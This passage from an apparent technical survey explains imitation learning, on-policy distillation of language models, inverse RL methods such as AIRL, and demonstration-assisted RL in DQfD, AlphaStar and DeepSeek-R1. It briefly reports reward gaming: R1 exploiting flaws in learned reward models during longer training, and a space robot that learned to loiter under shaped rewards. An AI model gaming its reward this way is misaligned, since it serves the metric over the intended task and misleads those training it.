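Foster and colleagues also show that the last row can't be improved without further assumptions. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner's shortfall is at least proportional to $H/n$. This holds even if the learner can query the expert, knows the dynamics and can recover from any mistake by losing 1 unit of reward.

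However, if the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$, whether or not the learner can query the expert. The guarantee also assumes that some candidate policy matches the expert, which may not be true when a small network copies a person. Online imitation can still do better on particular problems. In one constructed example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but correcting a bad first action is simple. DAgger can learn the correction and ignore the rule, whereas cloning has to learn the rule.

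Foster and colleagues tested only cloning, at different horizons, so their experiments don't compare it with DAgger. They rescaled rewards so that the expert's return did not grow with the horizon. On the walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 500, the cloned policy's shortfall stayed about the same or fell slightly as episodes got longer. It rose slightly in a simple driving game and more clearly in a task where a language model had to close brackets in the right order. In both tasks where it rose, longer episodes also seemed to require a more complex policy, which the theory allows for.

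These experiments favoured cloning because each expert was a neural network with the same architecture as its learner. Human demonstrators don't guarantee such a match, and the cloned robots in the previous section had trouble recovering from mistakes. GAIL and DAgger require an environment, which can help a great deal when mistakes lead to unfamiliar states. But an environment isn't essential for controlling compounding errors, since cloning with a suitable model and enough demonstrations can also do this.

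### Language models with a teacher on call

A language model's dynamics are fully known, unlike a robot's, but people can't label every token of every draft. On-policy distillation solves this by using a stronger model as the expert. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) presents on-policy distillation as a remedy for the mismatch between training and use described in the previous section, citing Ross and colleagues.

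The student model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the teacher then computes how likely it would have been to choose each token after the same preceding text. In the most common version, which *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) sets out, the training signal for each token is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the student writes that the sky is "green", a choice to which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.001, the signal is −5.3. The teacher can then also grade whatever the student writes after "green", a continuation that good demonstrations would rarely include.

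The signal, averaged over the student's choices, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Its maximum is zero, reached when the two match, so the objective doesn't reward the student for surpassing its teacher. It also encourages the student to concentrate on the teacher's most likely responses, whereas cloning tends to make the student cover all of the teacher's responses.

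DAgger's expert gives the correct action, but in this version of distillation the teacher only scores the token the student chose. Other versions compare several likely tokens at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that querying the teacher on a subset of tokens takes much less computation than comparing the whole vocabulary. The usual methods also require the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which rules out many pairings. Several 2026 papers try to remove this restriction.

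Another weakness is that the standard method largely suppresses updates to tokens the student is very sure of, even when the teacher disagrees (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*). An update's effect on a token's score is proportional to one minus the student's probability for that token. If the teacher gives a token about half the probability that the student does, the correction is about 50 times weaker when the student's probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5. Cao and colleagues instead compare the two probabilities directly, which restores much of the signal.

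The method is already in commercial use. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the developers of the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 used it to combine five specialised models into one. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it earlier in training, where the student continues passages from a text corpus and a fixed teacher grades the continuations. PPO updates the student's policy, but training needs no verifier or reward for correct answers, because the teacher's probabilities provide the whole training signal.

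## AIRL and inverse RL: inferring the reward from demonstrations

GAIL trains a policy that behaves like the expert but doesn't produce a usable reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) tries to infer the reward the expert was pursuing. If the roads or the robot later change, engineers can train a new policy on the same reward without collecting new demonstrations.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. It suggests two uses, teaching skills to machines and working out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

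### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. It is then equal for every action in that state, so only the consequences of the actions matter. As Oh, in the lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

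$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

A reward of zero everywhere makes every value zero, so it satisfies all these inequalities whatever the expert did. Ng and Russell excluded it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This is a heuristic, and the expert's actual reward may not maximize that margin.

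Rewards that look sensible can also be wrong. In the walker's world, the guide always takes the safe route. "The goal pays 1 and everything else pays 0" explains this as well as the true reward does, because the safe route always reaches the goal and the short one often doesn't. The difference appears only if someone improves the short route so that it succeeds 99 per cent of the time:

| Reward | Safe | Short, 60% success | Short, 99% success |
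|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | 1 | 8.8 |
| Goal pays 1, all else 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true reward is now higher for "short", but the inferred one is still higher for "safe" because it omits the penalty for each move. Both rewards give the same choice of route whenever the short route's success rate is below 95 per cent, so no number of demonstrations in the original world would reveal the mistake.

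### Maximum-entropy inverse RL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into one of fitting probabilities. They describe each path $\tau$ by its total features $f_\tau$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give each feature a weight in $\theta$. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, so that the model adds no preferences of its own. With deterministic dynamics, this gives

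$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, using the gradient

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_s D_s f_s.$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the average feature total in the demonstrations, $f_s$ contains the features of state $s$, and $D_s$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the model. If experts drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

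The algorithm needs the dynamics to compute $D_s$. It works backwards from the possible end states to find the probability of each action, and then forwards from the start to find how often each state occurs. It repeats both passes every time the weights change.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network supplied the dynamics, with over 300,000 road segments as states. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The model's most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route, by distance, on 53 per cent of the test trips. The route with the shortest expected travel time matched as closely on 43 per cent, and the route predicted by an earlier inverse RL method did so on 47 per cent.

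For random dynamics, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for road maps but not for the walker. The approximation exponentiates the reward of each outcome before averaging, so lucky outcomes dominate the average. Even with the true reward, it predicts that the walker will choose "short" 62 per cent of the time. Ziebart's later version, based on causal entropy, averages over outcomes before exponentiating, so it predicts "safe" 99.9 per cent of the time.

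Either version excludes the zero reward. If all rewards were zero, the walker would choose each route half the time, and ten safe trips in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. But the wider ambiguity remains. A reward of 17.5 at the goal and zero everywhere else gives the safe route the same advantage of 7 as the true reward, so the predicted behaviour is identical.

Seeing the same person act in a second environment can help identify the reward. Under the later version, a guide with the true reward would take the safe route 99.9 per cent of the time in the original world and 31 per cent after the improvement. Among rewards that depend only on the state reached, the only ones that fit both percentages subtract 1 for passing through B and give the goal 20 more than the pit, which matches the true reward up to a constant. Most datasets don't include a second environment.

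### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, which replaces the passes through known dynamics with rollouts. As in GAIL, training alternates between a discriminator and a policy. AIRL's discriminator, however, has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

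Here $D$ is the probability that the pair came from the expert, the reverse of the convention used for GAIL above. The learner already knows $\pi(a \mid s)$, the current policy's probability for the action, so it has to fit only $f$. The policy then receives the reward

$$\log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which, summed over an episode, is the maximum-entropy objective with $f$ as the reward.

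This form lets AIRL keep a reward when GAIL loses it. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere in both methods. In AIRL, $\exp f$ then equals the expert's action probability, so $f$ still ranks the actions. For a guide who takes the safe route 99.9 per cent of the time, $f$ in state A is about −0.001 for "safe" and −7 for "short".

Those numbers are the expert's advantages, and they make a poor reward in a different environment because an advantage depends on both what the expert wants and how the original environment worked. They would still penalise "short" by 7 even after its success rate had risen to 99 per cent.

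Fu and colleagues explain the problem through reward shaping. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so we can't tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward includes such a term. This ambiguity does harm when the learner attaches the extra reward to an action instead of to the state it leads to. Suppose it gives 8 for choosing "safe" in A and nothing for the move from B, so the total for the safe route is still 8. If a landslide then makes "safe" in A lead straight into the pit, the true return is −11, but the learned reward still gives 8.

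AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function, $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

$h$ is meant to absorb the value of each state, leaving only the reward in $g$. In the walker's world, the values are 8 in A and 9 in B. With the true reward for each step in place of $g$, the move from A to B gives −1 + 9 − 8 = 0. A short trip gives 9 − 8 = 1 if it succeeds and −11 − 8 = −19 if it fails, which averages to the same −7 as before.

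Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- The states are all linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.

The walker's world doesn't meet these conditions, because "short" has a random outcome and no state leads to A. Restricting $g$ to states would not be enough, since a reward of 17.5 at the goal also depends only on the state.

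### Transfer to a changed maze and a damaged robot

The experiments in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* test whether a learned reward still works after the dynamics change. In one task, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze, and the wall that it learned to go around on the left now requires a detour on the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and the researchers then shrink and disable two of its legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

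| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, moved to the new environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL scored nearly as well as training on the true reward. On the ant it reached about 41 per cent of the true-reward score, but the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its two hind legs, while GAIL's policy did not move forward.

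The comparison with GAIL is somewhat uneven, because AIRL trained a new policy in the changed environment while GAIL reused its old policy without further training. The state–action version of AIRL is a better control because it also trained a new policy on its learned reward. It failed on both tasks, so restricting the reward to states seems to explain the state-only version's better results.

Someone who needs only a policy for the original environment has little reason to do the extra work AIRL requires. Given 50 demonstrations on each of four standard tasks, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,643 for GAIL.

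### Route recommendation in Google Maps

Route planning suits inverse RL because every trip can have a different destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports the largest published real-world study of the method at the time. The road network had 200 million states, and training used 110 million routes that people had travelled with navigation on.

The researchers learned a reward instead of a policy because a policy needs a separate rule for every destination, while a reward scores each stretch of road once. Google can store these scores in a database and run an ordinary fast graph search for each request.

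The training algorithm is a compromise between older methods. It considers all paths for the first few steps from the driver's position, as maximum-entropy inverse RL does. After that, it follows only the best route. Considering all paths for ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the full maximum-entropy method.

The baseline used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Its best route exactly matched the driver's on 43 per cent of car trips worldwide. The learned reward raised this to 50 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and scooters in the test cities, the relative gain was about 24 per cent. Most of the improvement came from using inverse RL with a large reward model, since the new algorithm beat the next-best inverse RL method by only 0.4 per cent for cars and 0.2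 per cent for mopeds and scooters.

The 360-million-parameter model, which had a separate parameter for every road segment, could correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes, and the model learned to cancel the resulting penalty. But it will learn drivers' bad habits just as readily. Some drivers were presumably following the app's own suggestions, so their trips are weaker evidence of what they prefer.

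This was a favourable case for inverse RL. The road graph supplied the dynamics, so it was known where each turn led. The destination was also known, which removed much of the usual doubt about what the expert was trying to do.

### Offline inverse RL

The hospital from earlier has neither a simulator nor a reward, only records of what good doctors did. Offline inverse RL tries to infer the doctors' reward from such records. Most methods replace rollouts in the environment with rollouts in a learned model of it. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, do this as follows:

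1. They fit a dynamics model to recorded transitions $(s, a, s')$, which don't all have to come from the expert, and estimate how uncertain it is about each state and action.
2. They improve a policy inside the model, using the current reward estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty.
3. They adjust the reward so that the resulting policy makes the expert's recorded actions more likely, and return to step 2.

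The penalty, like CQL's, is meant to keep the policy away from actions the data doesn't cover. Zeng and colleagues prove that the error this approach introduces into the likelihood is at most proportional to the model's average error on the states and actions the expert visits. The data therefore doesn't have to cover everything, but the bound includes a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so small modelling errors can become large errors in the reward. In tests on simulated robots, the method beat earlier offline methods, especially when there were few demonstrations.

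*CLARE* (2023) makes the reward itself conservative by weighting each recorded state–action pair, then alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy inside a learned model.

The expert may also be wrong about the dynamics. Suppose the short route now succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but the guide doesn't know this and still takes the safe one. A learner that assumes the guide knows would conclude that the penalty for walking is very small or that the pit is far worse than it is. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's reward and beliefs about the dynamics together. Behaviour alone is often not enough to separate the two, so they set a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. They found that assuming the expert's beliefs were very accurate made the learned policy more robust.

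According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, an offline learner cannot explore behaviour missing from the demonstrations. If every recorded trip is safe, no method can use the data to learn where "short" leads. The penalty will keep the policy on the safe route, which is the right choice here, but the reward for falling into the pit will remain a guess. This weakens the main argument for learning a reward, since a new environment is likely to require the comparisons missing from the data. If the only aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, cloning is much simpler and doesn't need the next states.

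### Rewards for language models inferred from demonstrations

Inverse RL is easier with language models in one respect, because their dynamics are fully known and rollouts take little compute. Those dynamics also never change, so AIRL's main advantage doesn't apply. A learned reward is still useful for other purposes, such as training a model on its own responses or choosing the best of several drafts.

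In their 2024 paper, Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, trained a classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's, and used the classifier's score as the reward. Training the classifier to separate the demonstrations themselves from the model's responses can produce a poor reward. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, so the classifier could succeed by recognising GPT-4's choice of words, regardless of whether the response was good. The fine-tuned and original models are nearly the same, so differences in style matter less.

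They then sampled several responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-4 judged the results against ordinary fine-tuning and against the same selection procedure with a reward model trained on human preferences:

| Task | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | fine-tuning alone | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmlessness | preference-based reward | 42% | 35% | 23% |
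| Helpfulness | fine-tuning alone | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpfulness | preference-based reward | 32% | 30% | 38% |

So a reward inferred from demonstrations did about as well as one learned from comparisons. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, which may have favoured methods that imitate it. The models were also small, even for 2024.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to step-by-step reasoning. To keep the classifier from recognising who wrote the reasoning, they included the model's own reasoning among the positive examples when it reached the expert's answer, and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors among the negative examples. The best version of the reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.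 On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8 per cent when trained with the learned reward, compared with 70.1 per cent when fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Using the reward to choose among 16 attempts improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the reward located faulty reasoning steps with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy.

Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external verifier (a program that checks answers). But for school mathematics, comparing the model's final answer with the expert's amounts to checking it against an answer key. The results therefore don't show that the method would work for essays or legal advice, where two good answers rarely match.

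*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this check. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer beside an expert's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The critic earns a reward for being right, and the policy earns one for fooling it. The critic can also declare a tie, which can earn both roles partial credit. Without this option, the critic would have to guess at random once the policy matched the expert, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. Training also mixes in old pairs of answers so that the critic can still recognise earlier mistakes.

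RARO beat the best method without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and by 8.2 points on a broad set of math problems. On the puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a verifier. In poetry, which has no correct answers to check, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's, with GPT-5 as the judge. The poetry result is the most relevant to tasks without a verifier, although it depends on another model's judgments.

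RARO is closer to GAIL than to AIRL in what remains after training. Its critic learns to compare an answer with an expert's, so it does not provide a standalone score for answers to questions that no expert has answered. The rewards in the other two studies can score a response on its own.

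## DQfD, AlphaStar and DeepSeek-R1: demonstrations first, then a given reward

Some tasks have a clear reward that an untrained program almost never earns. In Go, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites as the standard case, the rules determine who has won, but a program that moves at random will practically never beat a competent player. AIRL's step of inferring a reward is unnecessary here because the task already has one.

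Consider a corridor with 20 two-way choices, where any error ends the run and only the far end pays a reward. A learner that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 runs. Every other run returns zero, so PPO and SAC have no reason to prefer one action to another. Demonstrations change the odds, even if the learner copies them badly:

| Share of choices the learner gets right | Successful runs per million |
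|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 37 |
| 80% | 11,500 |
| 90% | 122,000 |
| 95% | 358,000 |

At 80 per cent, about one run in 87 succeeds, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. Designers can instead add intermediate rewards for partial progress, but these can teach the wrong behaviour, as they did when the space robot learned to loiter.

The reward also means the demonstrations don't have to be as good. In imitation learning, the expert's behaviour is the target, so the learner copies the expert's faults too. When there is a reward, the demonstrations only have to bring the learner close enough to earn it sometimes. The learner can then find out by trial and error which parts of the demonstrated behaviour were mistakes.

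### Pre-training in DQfD

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a DeepMind method motivated by systems such as data centres, where engineers have logs from an earlier controller but no accurate simulator. The learner has to practise on the real system, so it needs to perform tolerably from the start. DQfD builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values by Q-learning from a replay buffer.

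Before it acts at all, DQfD makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone, using four losses:

- The ordinary Q-learning loss looks one step ahead.
- A ten-step version adds up ten recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate, which carries a late reward back to earlier states faster.
- A large-margin loss favours the demonstrator's action.
- A penalty on large network weights limits overfitting.

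If $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, the large-margin loss is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\,\big] - Q(s, a_E),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the walker's guide takes "safe" in A, but the network values "safe" at 7 and "short" at 9. The loss is 9.8 − 7 = 2.8, and it reaches zero only when "safe" is at least 0.8 ahead.

Without this loss, pre-training would have the problem that CQL addresses, in which Q-learning updates its values toward overestimates for untested actions. The loss is not sufficient by itself, because the network would rank the actions correctly but its values would not be consistent from one step to the next, so Q-learning could not use them as a starting point.

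DQfD then starts to act and adds its own transitions to the buffer, but never overwrites the demonstrations. It samples transitions more often if the network predicted their values badly, and gives demonstrations a bonus so that they are sampled more often too. The large-margin loss still applies, but only to the demonstrations.

This leaves a permanent but weak bias towards the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the guide had taken "short", and training samples that demonstration as often as the learner's own "safe" trips. Counting only the one-step and large-margin losses, the values settle at 1.5 for "short" and 7.5 for "safe", compared with true values of 1 and 8. The learner still picks the better route because the squared-error loss corrects larger errors more strongly, while the push from the margin loss stays constant. If "safe" had been less than 1 better than "short", the learner would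 have kept preferring the guide's bad choice.

### Scores on 42 Atari games

Hester and colleagues recorded one person playing each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. They compared DQfD with an improved DQN that had no demonstrations and with a network that only imitated the player.

DQfD scored higher than the improved DQN over the first million steps in 41 games, and the improved DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The gains were largest in games where rewards are rare. DQfD averaged 50.8 in Pitfall, where no earlier method had achieved a positive score. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 4,740, compared with a previous best of 3,706 from a method designed for games that are hard to explore.

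DQfD beat the player's best episode in 14 games, while pure imitation scored below the player in every game. This is good evidence that the reward can correct weak demonstrations. But in 13 other games, DQfD did not beat even the player's worst episode, so a few demonstrations and a reward do not guarantee human-level play.

How DQfD uses the demonstrations also matters. Hester and colleagues tested a simpler method that fills the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and then lets new experience overwrite them. It did worse than DQfD on both games they tried. In the hardest games, DQfD sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on. They attribute this to the agent reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful.

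Like CQL, DQfD uses the reward at each recorded step, so demonstrations that contain only states and actions would not be enough.

### AlphaStar's replays and league

A game of StarCraft II is like a much longer corridor, with thousands of actions over about ten minutes and about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. The main reward comes at the end and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why exploration is hard. A player who has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first with aircraft, because aircraft pay off only after a long and precise sequence of steps, which random variation will almost never produce.

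DeepMind therefore began with 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22 per cent. AlphaStar learned to predict their actions and then trained on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The network also received a summary of each player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings they built, so that it could learn many styles instead of an average of them.

Reinforcement learning followed, in a league of agents that all started from the supervised policy. An agent that plays only against itself can go round in circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents and trained three types of agent:

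- Main agents played against themselves and against past players, especially those that beat them.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

Throughout training, agents were penalized for departing from the supervised policy. The main agents also sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy drawn from the human replays.

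AlphaStar played anonymously on the official server at three stages of training. The last row gives its separate ratings for StarCraft's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg:

| Stage | Rating | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised learning | 3,699 on average | top 16% |
| After 27 days in the league | – | top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 | top 0.2% |

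Vinyals and colleagues also measured what the human data contributed, in shorter runs on one map with one race. The Elo scale sets a bot that never acts at 0:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Supervised learning only | 936 |
| Supervised start, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the supervised policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

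The game's own "very easy" bot scored 418, so the agent without human data would be expected to win fewer than one game in five against it. Reinforcement learning added 464 points to the copied policy when a penalty kept it near human play, but only 84 without the penalty. Like DQfD, AlphaStar benefited from using the demonstrations after practice had begun. A longer run from scratch might have got further, so the experiment doesn't show that learning without human data is impossible.

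### R1-Zero and automatically checked answers

In language models, a comparable reward comes from checking answers. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths question with the reference answer, or runs its code on a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 papers, *DeepSeekMath* and *Tulu 3*.

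A program that checks answers to mathematics questions can serve as an external reward. People have to supply the reference answers, but the program can then score any new attempt at those questions. Sun and van der Schaar disagree, arguing that even mathematics has no external reward because people have to build the checker from data.

Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Their first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without any worked examples. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the content of its reasoning.

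The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO needs a value network, which for a language model is usually about as large as the policy itself. It also has to predict from half an answer whether the finished answer will be right, which is hard when the model may still notice and fix a mistake. GRPO drops the value network and samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

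$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The policy then maximises PPO's clipped objective with these advantages, averaged over the group, minus a penalty for distance from a reference policy.

R1-Zero used groups of 16. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
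|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | no signal | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large boost, but a question that the model always fails teaches it nothing.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs less memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the report, describes a test on maths problems in which PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 but came close to it with $\lambda = 1$. That setting relies on the final reward instead of the value network's estimates.

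Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero could manage without demonstrations because its success rate started at 15.6 per cent. If the model has that chance of solving a question, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93 per cent of the time. In the corridor, only about one group in 65,000 would. This head start came from pre-training. According to the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1*, the pre-training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was given no curated set of demonstrations, but it had already learned from a vast amount of recorded reasoning.

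### What the worked examples added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples, which DeepSeek calls "cold-start" data.
2. Reinforcement learning on checked answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. A second round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These combined the model's own best answers with material such as writing tasks.
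4. More reinforcement learning, now with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety alongside the checked answers.

The worked examples came largely from R1-Zero, so they were themselves a product of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, and people and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. These demonstrations were mainly meant to make the reasoning pleasant to read, not to make the reward easier to find.

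Guo and colleagues report scores along the way:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | R1 after stage 2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

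After training on the worked examples alone, the model was 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, and reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. The final R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME and worse at science questions, but far better at following instructions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the worked examples, because R1 also received much more training of other kinds, but it gives little reason to think they were essential for R1's reasoning.

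Stage 4 also shows why DeepSeek preferred checked answers where it could get them. It used the learned rewards for general tasks only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led the model to exploit their flaws. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they were too difficult to check automatically.

### Can practice go beyond the base model?

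Since R1, researchers have argued about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ was in the tens or hundreds.

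For example, suppose the base model solves each of two questions 5 per cent of the time, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. Training has raised average accuracy from 5 to 50 per cent. But with 100 attempts per question, the base model almost always solves both at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that many of the correct answers a base model finds only after many attempts come from wrong reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better at every $k$. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) nevertheless concludes that the current training method mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve, and notes that some researchers expect larger gains in domains where the base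 model had less training. The objection is fair for maths questions with short answers, which a model can guess, but GRPO still gets no signal from a question the model never solves.

Several papers address this problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the questions a model can't solve are exactly those that standard training can't use, and that a suitable curriculum can make the model able to solve them. *VeriGate* (2026) uses only the checker's reward unless all the answers in a group are wrong. The checker's reward then gives no information, so the method falls back on a learned reward from a model that scores each reasoning step.

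*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) changes where attempts begin. Its method stores partial solutions and restarts from them, favouring points that the policy often reaches and from which the outcome is most uncertain. Restarts are easy with text, and they would help in the corridor too. A learner that starts two choices from the end succeeds one time in four, and can then start further back. The method beat GRPO on most of the maths and planning benchmarks tested and generated fewer tokens per update.

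Other changes fix problems in GRPO itself. *G3PO* (2026) lists several, including DAPO, which keeps the policy's outputs from losing variety too early, and Dr. GRPO, which removes a bias that made wrong answers longer. None of these changes helps when no program can check the answer, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human judgments.

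### Improving a cloned robot in two hours

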